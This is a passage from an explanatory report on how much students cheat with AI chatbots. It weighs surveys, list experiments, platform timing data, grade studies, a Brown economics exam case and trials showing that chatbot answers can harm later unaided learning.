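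Lin does penalise students who break the ban, but he hopes that most will follow it because they agree with it. Corbin and colleagues would presumably call this talk, especially since Lin describes using the essay in an online course, where he can't watch anyone write. The argument from practice is also a better reason to ask students to follow the ban than to punish them for breaking it. A student who skips the practice mainly harms herself, so a teacher who wants to penalise her needs a further reason, such as fairness to her classmates.

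Some bans cover a whole school rather than one teacher's classroom. The Miami Herald reported that UC Berkeley's law school banned nearly all AI use in May 2026.

### What professors write on Reddit

Kumar, Serrano and Lin are three professors with strong opinions. Mohammadi, Keramati and Rismanchian (2026), in *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI*, looked at a larger group, the people who post on r/Professors, a Reddit forum for university teachers. They searched for posts written after ChatGPT's release that contained words such as "ChatGPT", "plagiarism", "Turnitin" and "proctoring", and collected about 2.01 million threads and comments. They then drew a random sample of 2,000, about one in every thousand, and sorted the opinions in it into themes by hand.

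Leaving aside university policy, they found three kinds of reasons for discouraging cheating:

- Teachers wanted to protect learning. One wrote that students use ChatGPT for the "difficult" parts of writing, such as finding a topic or connecting ideas, and so never practise them.
- Teachers wanted to protect their own wellbeing. One was tired of wondering whether a human had written the work, and switched to handwritten essays. Another was sad that students had become suspicious and wouldn't even answer when asked how they were.
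- Teachers cared about integrity and equity, although one felt torn between supporting inclusive education and confronting widespread dishonesty that institutions had little appetite to address.

The most varied strategies changed the work itself. Teachers moved writing into the classroom, gave marks for drafts and notes, questioned students orally, or set "bait" questions that a student who had followed the course would answer differently from a chatbot. Some used proctoring software, browsers that lock students into a test, or AI detectors as a first warning. Others talked to students. One asked a class whether they would be happy to receive a love letter written by GPT, and most said no. Another tried to frighten students by giving ChatGPT a document that looked blank but contained hidden text. ChatGPT summarised the text, and the teacher told students that AI tools can leave traces in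 many ways.

The study is a useful catalogue of what some teachers think and do. It can't show how common these views and practices are, because Mohammadi and colleagues don't count how many posts fell under each theme. Even a count wouldn't establish this, because people choose whether to post on r/Professors, teachers with a grievance probably post more than contented ones, and a few prolific users could account for many of the comments. The forum is also for university teachers, so the study provides little evidence about schools.

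Surveys suggest that the worry extends well beyond Reddit. Yisu reports that three quarters of the Brown faculty who answered the AI committee's survey were worried about cheating with AI, and that a 2025 national survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities produced a matching figure. But these figures don't show whether worried teachers favour detectors, exams or conversations with students.

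### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement with Pope and Lee is about values, such as how many honest students a school should inconvenience to stop one cheat. Much of the rest depends on five matters of fact:

1. How much students misuse AI. If very few hand in a chatbot's work, supervising everyone is a high price to pay. If most do, marks for unsupervised work mean very little.
2. Whether teachers can prove misuse. Kumar's plan needs a detector that almost never flags an honest student's writing.
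3. Whether pledges and rules bind students when nobody is watching. Lin's ban depends on this, and so does any school that trusts students with graded homework.
4. Whether secured assessment, which lets an institution vouch that the work is the student's own, measures enough of what courses teach. A two-hour exam may show that a student can build an argument, but not that she can research a long essay and revise it.
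5. Whether teachers meet the standard they set for students. A teacher who secretly has a chatbot write her feedback is badly placed to punish a student for secretly having one write an essay.

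## How many students admit to cheating with AI

When researchers ask university students directly whether they have cheated with AI, roughly one in ten say yes. Surveys that hide each student's answer have produced estimates of more than 20 percent. When Harvard's student newspaper asked graduating seniors whether they had used AI on an assignment against an instructor's wishes, a third said they had. Some of this variation comes from students hiding what they did, but much of it comes from differences in what the questions count as cheating.

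### High schools before and after ChatGPT

The most direct evidence on whether ChatGPT increased cheating comes from three American high schools where researchers had surveyed students before its release in November 2022. Lee, Pope and their colleagues surveyed the same schools afterwards and compared the answers in *Cheating in the age of generative AI*. Self-reported cheating stayed fairly stable overall, although some behaviours changed, and cheating with classmates changed differently from cheating with AI.

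In a 2023 interview with Stanford Graduate School of Education, Pope said that the share of students reporting at least one cheating behaviour in the past month had stayed the same or fallen slightly in that year's surveys, which included new questions about AI. If those questions counted towards the total, students had more ways to be counted as cheating, which makes the lack of a rise slightly stronger evidence that cheating had not increased.

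Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a survey of 4,354 students at six American high schools about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. In *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, they again concluded that AI had not changed the patterns of academic integrity there.

This is decent evidence that ChatGPT did not quickly turn honest teenagers into cheats, but much weaker evidence about how much of their work they have chatbots do. Suppose 65 of 100 students copy homework or share answers in a typical month. If 20 of those 65 also start handing in chatbot essays, the share who cheated at least once is still 65 percent.

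The surveys also lack a comparison group, because ChatGPT reached every school at once. Cheating on tests fell between 2008 and 2012 in the Josephson Institute's surveys. If other kinds of cheating were also falling around 2022, total cheating could have stayed flat even if AI caused a rise. And three or six schools are too few to represent all American high schools.

The surveys have one advantage over most of the university studies. They ask about specific acts and never about "cheating" as such, as Lee noted to Stanford Graduate School of Education, so a student can admit to an act without deciding whether she is a cheat.

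### Why students might not tell the truth

Pope thinks students are surprisingly honest in anonymous surveys, especially when they know the results will help improve their school. But *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) warns that students may under-report their AI use to look competent or avoid negative judgments. Some students deny using AI even when their own work shows they did.

How much students admit also depends on how exposed they feel. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a small pilot study, about a third of the students who had generated code with AI admitted in a survey to plagiarising with it. The researchers invited 15 students to an interview, and only one accepted. Students may have many reasons to decline, but a plausible one is that they find it easier to admit to cheating in a survey than to discuss it with a researcher.

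### How a list experiment works

A list experiment is a way to estimate how many people have done something without any of them having to admit it. Here is an invented example:

1. A researcher splits a large number of students into two groups at random.
2. Students in group A see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have a part-time job." They report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.80.
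3. Students in group B see the same four statements and a fifth, "I have handed in work that AI wrote when the rules forbade it." They also report only a number, and their average is 1.89.
4. The researcher subtracts one average from the other. Because the groups are random, group B would also have averaged about 1.80 on the harmless statements. Each student who did the forbidden thing adds exactly one to her count, and everyone else adds nothing. The extra 0.09 per student therefore means that about 9 percent did it.

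A student in group B who answers "two" gives nothing away, since any two of the five statements could be true of her.

The subtraction works only if the groups are random, students count honestly, and the sensitive statement does not change how they answer the harmless ones. If all five statements are true of a student, answering "five" would reveal that she had cheated, so she may say "four" instead. Researchers reduce this risk by including one harmless statement that most people will accept and another that most will reject.

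The main drawback is imprecision. Students' counts vary for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as whether they own a bicycle, and that variation can hide a small difference between the groups. With about 460 students in each group and answers as varied as those in the Vietnamese study below, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 9 percent would be compatible with nobody having cheated. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take roughly 9,000 students in each group.

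### Vietnam and Britain

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment on 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Students said how many statements on a list were true of them, but not which ones. The control group saw only harmless statements, such as having received a top mark in any subject or planning to take summer courses. A second group also saw a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT. That group averaged 2.058 true statements and the control group 1.821, so an estimated 23.7 percent of students had cheated with ChatGPT.

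Nguyen and Goto then asked the control group directly, and only 9.6 percent admitted to cheating with ChatGPT. These students had good reason to be careful, because their university reminds them every semester that it punishes cheating and can expel repeat offenders, and the university's own schools sent out the survey.

A third group saw a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. The two methods gave similar estimates, 21.6 percent from the list and 22.5 percent from asking directly. The share of students who openly said they planned to cheat was about the same as the share the list experiment suggested had already done so. Perhaps students felt safer admitting to a plan because a university is unlikely to expel them for something they haven't done.

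The headline finding that cheating is almost three times as common as students admit is uncertain. Given the margin of error, the true share of students who cheat could be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent. The two methods gave results 14 points apart, but the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 28 points.

The results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto report that about 33 percent of female students in their later years of study had cheated, 43 points higher than among new female students. That implies a cheating rate of about minus 10 percent among the new students, which is impossible. The negative figure is a sign that the samples were too small, though Nguyen and Goto describe it as finding no proof of cheating in that group. Their advice that universities should manage male students more closely is based on comparisons like this one.

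Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, found a similar result in Britain. In August 2024 he recruited undergraduates beyond their first year through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research anonymously. About 1,250 took part in the list experiment. When asked directly, 8.9 percent of students said they had used AI tools to cheat in the past 12 months. The estimate from the list experiment was 21.9 percent, with a range of about 9 to 35 percent.

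Doubt about what counts as cheating could explain much of the British gap, which doesn't necessarily mean that more than half of the cheats lied when Newton asked them directly. Besides yes and no, his direct question offered the answer "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating," and 9.4 percent of students chose it. The list experiment had no such option, so those students had to decide whether to count the statement as true. If most of them counted it, the comparable direct figure would be about 18 percent, close to the list estimate. Such doubt can't explain the Vietnamese gap in the same way, because Nguyen and Goto offered only yes and no.

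Newton also asked students to describe what they had done, and their answers show that they understood the word "cheat" differently. Those who called their use of AI cheating included a student who had uploaded a PDF to ChatGPT and asked it to write the essay, a dyslexic student who had AI turn their own research notes into first drafts and then rewrote them, and a student who had only asked questions when stuck. One student who had ChatGPT write an essay plan and another who used it to paraphrase an essay said this was not cheating. Yet 85 percent of the students in Newton's survey agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI. Some were probably overconfident, and some had courses with unclear rules.

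In 29 of the roughly 180 usable comments, students described having AI produce the main content of their work. That is about 4 percent of the 733 students who got the direct question. The true share is probably higher because nobody had to describe their cheating in detail, but 4 percent is a useful minimum for the kind of cheating that worries teachers most.

### Letting a coin answer

*Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) explains another indirect method, the randomised response technique, which protects students by adding chance to their answers. In a simple version, each student secretly tosses a coin. Students who get heads must say yes whatever they have done, and students who get tails answer truthfully. A yes doesn't show that a student cheated, because the coin may have landed heads.

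The researcher can still estimate how many students did it. Suppose 550 of 1,000 students say yes. About 500 of them got heads and had to say yes. The other 50 come from the 500 students who got tails, so about 10 percent of students did it.

*Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) used this technique with 498 students from three faculties of a large European university to estimate how many had used AI without permission in examinations. Most surveys group examinations with coursework. The technique requires innocent students who get heads to say they cheated. Some may refuse, and each refusal lowers the estimate. With a few hundred students, chance can also distort the result substantially.

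### The largest study

A far larger survey, by Chirikov and his co-authors, covered more than 95,000 American undergraduates and was published in *Science* in May 2026. It also used an indirect method to make it easier for students to answer honestly. According to Kapoor, about two thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9 percent of those users had cheated with it. The figure was 7 percent among monthly users and 26 percent among daily users.

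In Kapoor's version, 9 percent of students who used AI had cheated with it, or about 6 percent of all students. Other accounts apply the 9 percent to all students, but Kapoor's version fits the other numbers better. Almost 40 percent of students used AI at least monthly. If 9 percent of AI users cheated, the rate among these regular users would be between 10 and 15 percent, which is plausible for a mixture of monthly, weekly and daily users. If 9 percent of all students cheated, the rate among regular users would be at least 18 percent, and a large part of this group would need to be using AI every day.

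Daily users of AI were about four times as likely to have cheated as monthly users, but Chirikov told Kapoor that nobody knows whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students who are inclined to cheat use AI more. Daily users also have many more chances to cheat, because they use AI about 30 times as often. Each use may therefore be less likely to involve cheating for a daily user than for a monthly one.

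Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University criticised the study in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026). They objected first that the data came from spring 2024. That May, chatbots began to handle images and audio as well as text, and in September new reasoning models made many supposedly AI-proof tasks vulnerable. Chan and Brownell called the data "immediately obsolete" for current teaching and policy decisions.

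Chan and Brownell also thought the question was too narrow. It asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that this might not be allowed. They argued that this wording covers essays and lab reports but not looking up the answer to a multiple-choice question, and large biology courses use many multiple-choice questions. Only 5 percent of biology students reported cheating, which may reflect how their departments test them rather than how honest they are.

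This second criticism is a strong argument against comparing subjects. It matters less for the overall figure, though it suggests that figure is too low. Chirikov told Kapoor that it probably is, because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed. He added that the survey already feels as if it came "from a past life."

It is harder to say how much has changed since spring 2024. In HEPI's surveys, the share of British undergraduates who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work quadrupled between 2024 and 2026, so figures from 2024 may be out of date. At Harvard, however, students' reports of forbidden AI use have barely changed.

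### A third of Harvard seniors

The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, surveys each graduating class. The Class of 2026 started a few months before ChatGPT was released, so its members had the chatbot for almost their whole degree. *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Lemann and Ory, 2026) reports that 25 percent of the seniors who responded said they had cheated in an academic context, down from a peak of 47 percent in the Class of 2024. But 33 percent said they had used AI for an assignment against instructor permission, about the same as in previous years.

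These two answers are consistent only if some students broke an instructor's rule on AI without thinking of it as cheating. If roughly the same students answered both questions, at least 8 percent of seniors did this, or about a quarter of those who used AI against the rules. The real share is probably higher, because some of the 25 percent will have cheated only in other ways.

Some of these students may have only had a chatbot fix the grammar in an essay for a course that banned AI altogether. Others may have handed in whole essays written by AI and found a reason to excuse it. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, sees something similar among teenagers. He says in *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?* (Prothero, 2026) that schools often lack policies that separate cheating from responsible use, and that "kids are just filling in the gaps themselves." But gaps in the rules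 don't explain the Harvard result well, because the Crimson asked about AI use that the instructor had not permitted.

The gap also makes the fall in cheating from 47 to 25 percent hard to interpret. Harvard students may have become more honest, or they may have stopped counting some things as cheating once they became common. The steady figure for forbidden AI use somewhat supports the second explanation, though cheating without AI could have fallen at the same time.

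Very few of the students who used AI against the rules were disciplined. According to Lemann and Ory, 93 percent said nobody had caught them, 4.5 percent said they had been caught but not disciplined, and 2.6 percent said they had been disciplined. Students can't always know whether a teacher noticed, because some teachers who suspect AI use say nothing when they can't prove it. The survey also covers only graduating seniors, so it would miss anyone whose punishment delayed their degree. Even so, if these answers are roughly right, Harvard students had little reason to fear getting caught breaking a rule on AI.

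The respondents were seniors who chose to answer a student newspaper's survey at one very selective university, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the problem with wording probably does. A survey that asks students whether they have "cheated with AI", as Newton's and Nguyen and Goto's did, will miss those who broke a rule but don't consider it cheating. A list experiment doesn't fix this, because it encourages honesty from students who want to hide their cheating but doesn't change the answers of those who sincerely believe they did nothing wrong.

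### What students think their classmates do

Teenagers' impressions of cheating at their schools sound much worse than most of these figures. McClain and colleagues reported that most American teenagers saw AI cheating as a regular occurrence at their school, based on the 59 percent who thought it happened at least somewhat often, including about a third who thought it happened extremely or very often. Only 14 percent said it happened rarely or never, and 15 percent weren't sure.

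Teenagers can report that AI cheating is a regular occurrence at their school without cheating themselves, so the 59 percent figure is not the share who cheat. If 50 students in a school of 1,000 had chatbots write their homework every week, all 1,000 could truthfully say that AI cheating happened regularly there, even if the other 950 had never done it.

Teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork were more likely to think cheating was common, and 76 percent thought so. They may know more about cheating, have friends who also use AI, or find it comforting to believe that everyone cheats. McClain and colleagues' figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

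Some researchers try to check what students say about their own AI use by asking about their classmates' use. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, described an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago in which 60 percent said they used AI tools, but 90 percent believed that the average student on campus did. The researchers suspected that students were hiding their own use out of shame. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting they were lazy or unable to do the work alone. The researchers also thought that students might overestimate others' use because they so often see AI open on classmates' laptops.

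However, the two percentages may not conflict. If 60 percent of students use AI, the average student uses it, and the 90 percent who said so were right. To find out whether students overestimate AI use, researchers have to ask them what share of their classmates use it. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study at a liberal arts college, students guessed on average that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62 percent reported using it at least occasionally during the semester. The questions were not identical, but the answers were close enough to cast doubt on the idea that students everywhere hide their own AI use or exaggerate everyone else's. Both surveys were about using AI, though, and students have more reason to hide cheating.

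Overestimating how much classmates use AI could still do harm. The Hechinger Report compares AI use to binge drinking, which students also tend to think is more common than it is. More than 25 years ago, colleges began to worry that their warnings made heavy drinking seem normal, and many started publicising that most students drank moderately. Some public health officials said that heavy drinking then declined. A school could try the same with AI cheating, but only if it had a figure that students would believe.

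### From students to essays

Most of these surveys measure the share of students who have cheated at least once, but the most useful figure for a teacher would be the share of submitted work that AI wrote against the rules. Newton estimates that about 22 percent of British students cheated with AI within a year. Suppose each student hands in ten assignments. If those who cheated used AI on just one, about 2 percent of assignments would be affected, and a teacher marking 50 essays would expect about one suspect essay. If they used it on all ten, 22 percent would be affected, and the teacher would expect 11.

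Surveys could narrow this down by asking how often students cheated and on what kind of work. Challenge Success already asks how often students did each thing in the past month, which is better than a yes-or-no question about the past year. But students who cheat often may lose count, and may be more embarrassed to admit the true number than a single lapse. Students also can't report breaking a rule they didn't know existed, however the question is worded.

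## What grades, study time and exam results show

Records of students' work don't depend on what students are willing to admit. By 2025, high-school and college students on one American mathematics platform were spending roughly 30 percent less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot, relative to problems they couldn't. The effect of chatbots on course grades looks much smaller, and researchers disagree about whether it exists. These records rarely show a student using a chatbot, so their value depends on how well researchers can rule out other explanations.

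### Problems that students can paste

ALEKS, owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, is an online platform that teaches and tests mathematics, choosing problems to suit what each student seems to know. More than four million students use it each year. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues analysed 3.2 million ALEKS learning records from 2015 to 2025, covering fifth grade (ages 10 to 11) to college algebra.

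They compared two kinds of problem. Word problems, such as working out how to mix two solutions, consist entirely of text, so a student can copy one into a chatbot and type the answer back into ALEKS within seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it around on the screen, which leaves no text to copy. (The difference is shrinking, because chatbots can now read screenshots and some AI agents can operate a browser.)

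Researchers call this method difference-in-differences because it compares how two groups changed over time. Suppose both kinds of problem took ten minutes before ChatGPT, and that graph problems later took nine minutes and word problems six. Something like a better website or better-prepared students might have cut the minute from graph problems, and it presumably cut a minute from word problems too. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the further drop from nine minutes to six.

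In the real data, time on graph problems stayed stable, while time on word problems fell a little further each quarter after ChatGPT's release. For college students, Rismanchian and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.0284 per quarter on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal percentage changes. It converts to a percentage like this:

1. One quarter multiplies the time by e^−0.0284, or about 0.972, which is a fall of 2.8 percent.
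2. Over eleven quarters, the logarithm changes by 11 × −0.0284 = −0.312.
3. e^−0.312 is about 0.73, so by the eleventh quarter students were spending about 27 percent less time on word problems than the trend in graph problems would predict.

Multiplying 2.8 by 11 would give 31 percent, which is too high because each quarter's fall starts from a smaller number. The results differed a lot by age:

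| Students | Change in time on word problems after 11 quarters | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | −1 percent | −9 to +7 |
| Middle school | −9 percent | −15 to −3 |
| High school | −31 percent | −37 to −25 |
| College | −27 percent | −34 to −19 |

This pattern fits AI use, since older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to chatbots. The method assumes that the two kinds of problem would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. In high school and college, their trends already differed a little before its release, but word problems were becoming slightly slower, the opposite of the later change. When Rismanchian and colleagues allowed for this difference, the estimated falls grew to 36 or 37 percent.

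The 27 percent fall in average time could come from some students pasting every word problem into a chatbot or from many students pasting some of them. If pasting a problem saves 80 percent of the time, students would need to paste about one in three to produce a fall of this size. If it saves half the time, they would need to paste just over half. It is also unclear how much of this was cheating, because these were learning exercises and some teachers may have allowed chatbots.

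### The same kinds of problem under supervision

A more innocent possible explanation for the ALEKS result is that students needed less time because they had become better at word problems, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

Rismanchian and colleagues studied 12.2 million response times from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students may take. Some students sit the test in a campus testing centre with a human proctor, and others take it remotely with nobody watching. In unsupervised tests, the time students spent on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters, but it didn't change in proctored tests.

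If students had really become faster at word problems, they should have been faster in the testing centre too. Colleges, not the researchers, decided who had a proctor, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a constant difference in ability wouldn't produce this result. The cause would have to be something that changed after 2022 and affected only unsupervised students' work on word problems, and it is hard to think of anything except outside help.

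This comparison covers placement tests, not the coursework behind the 27 and 31 percent figures. The fall may have been smaller because students had more reason to be careful in a test that decided which course they would take.

### What students still knew

Rismanchian and colleagues also asked whether students were learning less. ALEKS normally picks each test question based on the student's earlier answers, which makes scores hard to compare. So the researchers looked only at the extra questions, one in 30, that the platform picks independently of those answers.

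Over eleven quarters, the odds that a student answered a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent in proctored tests and rose by 85 percent in unsupervised tests. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these figures are not changes in the percentage of correct answers. If 60 percent of students used to get a question right, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 25 percent fall brings the odds to 1.125, so about 53 percent now get it right. An 85 percent rise brings them to about 2.8, or 74 percent.

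A weaker generation of students or a changed curriculum should have pushed both results in the same direction. Chatbots easily explain the difference, because students can use them on unsupervised questions but not in the testing centre.

The fall in proctored scores is the weakest of the main ALEKS findings. It comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The 25 percent figure is based on the assumption that the effect grows steadily each quarter. When Rismanchian and colleagues compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, they found a fall of 18 percent, which could plausibly be due to chance.

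It is also uncertain whether chatbots caused this fall. The students who took the placement tests were a different group from those whose coursework the researchers timed, so nobody can check whether the students who pasted their homework were the ones who failed the test questions. Placement tests also reflect years of earlier schooling, and many of these students were in school during the pandemic. If that disruption hurt their ability to solve word problems more than their ability to work with graphs, it could explain some of the fall in proctored scores, though not the rise in unsupervised ones.

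Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has interned there. Rismanchian and colleagues recommend problems that chatbots can't easily solve, and the company could benefit from selling them. But the study's results are awkward for ALEKS, because they imply that the platform credits some students with knowledge they don't have.

### More A grades in Texas

If chatbots do some of students' coursework, grades should rise most in courses with the most work a chatbot can do. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested this with 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas. He used syllabuses from autumn 2022, published before ChatGPT's release, to work out what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding, then compared autumn grades from 2018 to 2025.

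After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. The average course fell between these extremes, with writing and coding making up 24 percent of its tasks, which implies that its share of A grades rose by about 3 points from 44 percent. Coding accounted for only about 1 percent of tasks, so the finding is mostly about writing.

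Grades could have improved without cheating if students learned more with AI's help, or if stronger students started choosing courses with more writing. To separate these possibilities from cheating, Chirikov divided the courses by how much take-home work counted towards the grade. More writing and coding made almost no difference to the share of A grades in courses where take-home work counted for less, but the effect was 16 points larger where it counted for more. Students who had learned more, or were already stronger, should have done better in exams as well.

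This is good evidence that the rise in grades came from unsupervised work, but Chirikov couldn't observe who used AI or whether their instructors allowed it. His check on oral presentations, where chatbots are less useful, is also weak. It found no significant effect on grades, but few courses rely heavily on presentations, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for writing and coding.

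### A less clear answer from Michigan

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no robust effect of generative AI's availability on grades at the University of Michigan. They used 2019 syllabuses to measure how much of each course's final grade came from work students did out of the instructor's sight, and compared grades in about 1,400 courses between 2016 and 2025.

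The main difficulty was the pandemic, which disrupted teaching and grading from 2020 to 2022. Early in the pandemic, grades in courses with more unsupervised work fell relative to other courses. If the pandemic's effects had worn off by 2023, the right comparison is with the years before 2020, and grades in a fully unsupervised course rose by 0.01 points on a four-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the effects persisted, the right comparison is with 2020 to 2022, and the rise is a statistically significant 0.07 points.

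Zumel Dumlao and colleagues say the data can't show which assumption is right, so they draw firm conclusions only where both give the same answer. They rule out a rise of more than about 0.11 points, less than half the step from a B− to a B.

Chirikov's Texas study found a rise of 0.12 grade points, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so its result is compatible with Michigan's. According to Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, a study by Hausman and colleagues found that grades in courses with mostly take-home assessment at an Israeli university rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. All three studies suggest that any effect on average grades is small.

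Chirikov thinks AI is making grades less informative about students' skills, but Zumel Dumlao and colleagues think the effects are too small to show this yet. They also found that the link between students' entrance test scores and their grades did not weaken much more in courses with more unsupervised work than in other courses. If many weak students had been using chatbots to get top marks, the link should have weakened most in the courses with more unsupervised work.

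However, grades could change little even if students often cheat. Grades at Michigan already averaged about 3.5 out of 4, so they had little room to rise. Instructors who grade on a curve can keep the average the same whatever students hand in, and others may have raised their standards for take-home work. A student who hands in a chatbot's B+ essay instead of writing their own B+ essay doesn't change the average. Michigan's syllabus archive also lacks some of the largest programmes, including business and computer science.

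### What students handed in

*Artificial Integrity* (Rismanchian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that looked for signs of AI in the answers of 81 undergraduates at an American research university. Between 41 and 70 percent of the students showed "concerning" AI use at least once, depending on which signs the researchers counted. Use was concerning if a chatbot did most of the work and the student contributed little or nothing. According to a summary in the ALEKS paper, which shares a lead author with this study, a fifth of the students relied heavily on chatbots for all their written assignments.

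*Measuring Students' Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, a conference abstract that probably describes an earlier stage of the same project, explains how the researchers looked for these signs. They recruited students from three philosophy courses to take an online course on intellectual virtues, and told them only afterwards that the study was about AI. They checked the answers for hidden formatting code copied along with a chatbot's text, and for content suggesting that a student had pasted the question into a chatbot. They found at least one of these signs in the work of 23 percent of students.

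Two researchers also read a random 15 percent of the answers and agreed on which ones a chatbot had probably written. Adding these raised the share of students flagged to 36 percent, which is described in the abstract as an underestimate because the researchers read only this sample. Leftover formatting code is fairly strong evidence that text came from a chatbot, while a reader's opinion that an answer sounds like AI is weaker evidence, so the lower figures are safer than the 70 percent.

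More than half of the students who had clearly used AI denied it. That may be only 20 or 30 people, but it suggests that surveys based on self-reports can miss a large share of AI use. The 41 to 70 percent range is harder to apply elsewhere, because these students had agreed to take an extra course for a study and may have cared less about it than about the courses in their degree.

### Serrano's exam at Brown

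Roberto Serrano's economics class at Brown gives a more dramatic comparison, between an exam students took at home and one they took in a classroom. On 5 March 2026, 86 students took his closed-book midterm at home and weren't supposed to use notes or anything else. The average was 96 out of 100, and 40 students got perfect scores. Gioino reports that the average in previous years had been between 65 and 80, and Serrano had deliberately made this exam harder.

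Serrano's graders then ran the questions through ChatGPT. One question had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT gave a convoluted argument that also appeared in dozens of students' exams. Other evidence suggests that some students shared answers. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions.

Serrano told the class that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if its results didn't roughly match the midterm's. According to Tom's Hardware, 18 students then dropped the course and nine skipped the final. The remaining 59 averaged 48, by far the lowest average for a final in the course's history. Three scored zero, and only two came within 10 percent of their midterm score. CTech reported that Serrano lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40, but 19 students still failed.

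The fall from 96 to 48 has several possible causes besides cheating. The final may have covered different or harder material, and some students were probably still anxious about sitting in a classroom after the shooting. Students also had unlimited time for the midterm, according to Notebookcheck. That could explain some of the high midterm scores, but probably not 40 perfect ones on an unusually hard exam, and it can't explain why so many students chose ChatGPT's odd proof.

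The class had 86 students. Serrano had never had more than 30 in this course before, and described the usual students as few but very good. Some of the 86 may have enrolled because they expected take-home exams, and the larger class was probably weaker on average. That would help explain the poor results on the final, but it makes the midterm results more suspicious, because a weaker class should have done worse than earlier classes on a harder exam.

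The two averages also cover different groups, because 27 students left before the final. Those who left included 22 of the 40 students with perfect midterm scores but only five of the other 46. Perfect scorers had slightly more to lose if the midterm didn't count, but the others had averaged about 92, so this can't explain much of the difference in how many left. More likely, many of the perfect scorers knew they couldn't repeat their result. If so, the final average would have been lower had they stayed.

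Taken together, this is strong evidence that many students cheated on the midterm and that many of them used AI. It doesn't show exactly how many did, or which ones. Some students may have taken the midterm honestly but done badly on the final because they had let a chatbot do their homework all term. Brown was still looking into the case in July 2026, according to Jewish World Review. The class became famous because its results were so extreme, which makes it a poor guide to how much students cheat in other courses.

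### Whether using AI harms learning

Sylvia Kuo, another economist at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that her students' exam scores had fallen over the past year, although the content had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She believes students aren't doing the thinking that would prepare them for the exam, but she can't tell from the scores alone whether AI caused the drop.

A randomised trial can answer that question better, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. The ALEKS paper by Rismanchian and colleagues summarises one that Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without it. When everyone later took an exam without AI, the students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower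 than the others.

The trial also included a chatbot with safeguards, which gave students hints instead of complete answers. With this version, most of the harm to exam scores disappeared. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the trial as evidence that AI tutors can improve later unaided work, because the safeguards largely prevented a loss rather than producing a gain. The result still matters for schools because it suggests that the harm comes from getting the answers, not from using AI as such.

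Three more recent experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), which the ALEKS paper also describes, had similar results. People did better at mathematics and reading while they had AI help, but afterwards they gave up sooner and did worse without it.

These trials make the fall in proctored ALEKS scores more believable. They also suggest that permitting AI may not prevent the loss of learning. A student who is allowed to use a chatbot for homework isn't cheating when she has it do the problems, but she may learn as little as one who breaks the rules to do the same.

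In *Characterizing Students’ LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati followed 68 undergraduates in a course that let them use AI on homework if they reported how. Each week the students summarised and criticised a research paper at home, and the instructors graded this work only for completion. Three times a term, the students did the same kind of task in class without help.

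Students who had used AI for their homework scored lower on the first in-class exam than those who hadn't, although the gap shrank over the term. Students who used it for more than half of their assignments had lower average scores throughout. Students who wrote their own draft and asked the AI to improve or check it tended to do better than those who had it produce most of the content.

Park and colleagues suggest that many students learned from their exam results how to use AI without harming their learning. That would be encouraging for Pope and Lee, who want schools to teach students to use AI well. But the study wasn't an experiment, and weaker students may have used AI more. The gap could also have narrowed for other reasons, such as students getting used to the exam. If Park and colleagues are right, the in-class exams were an important part of how students learned to use AI well,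 because they showed students what they couldn't yet do alone.

### Why the surveys stayed flat

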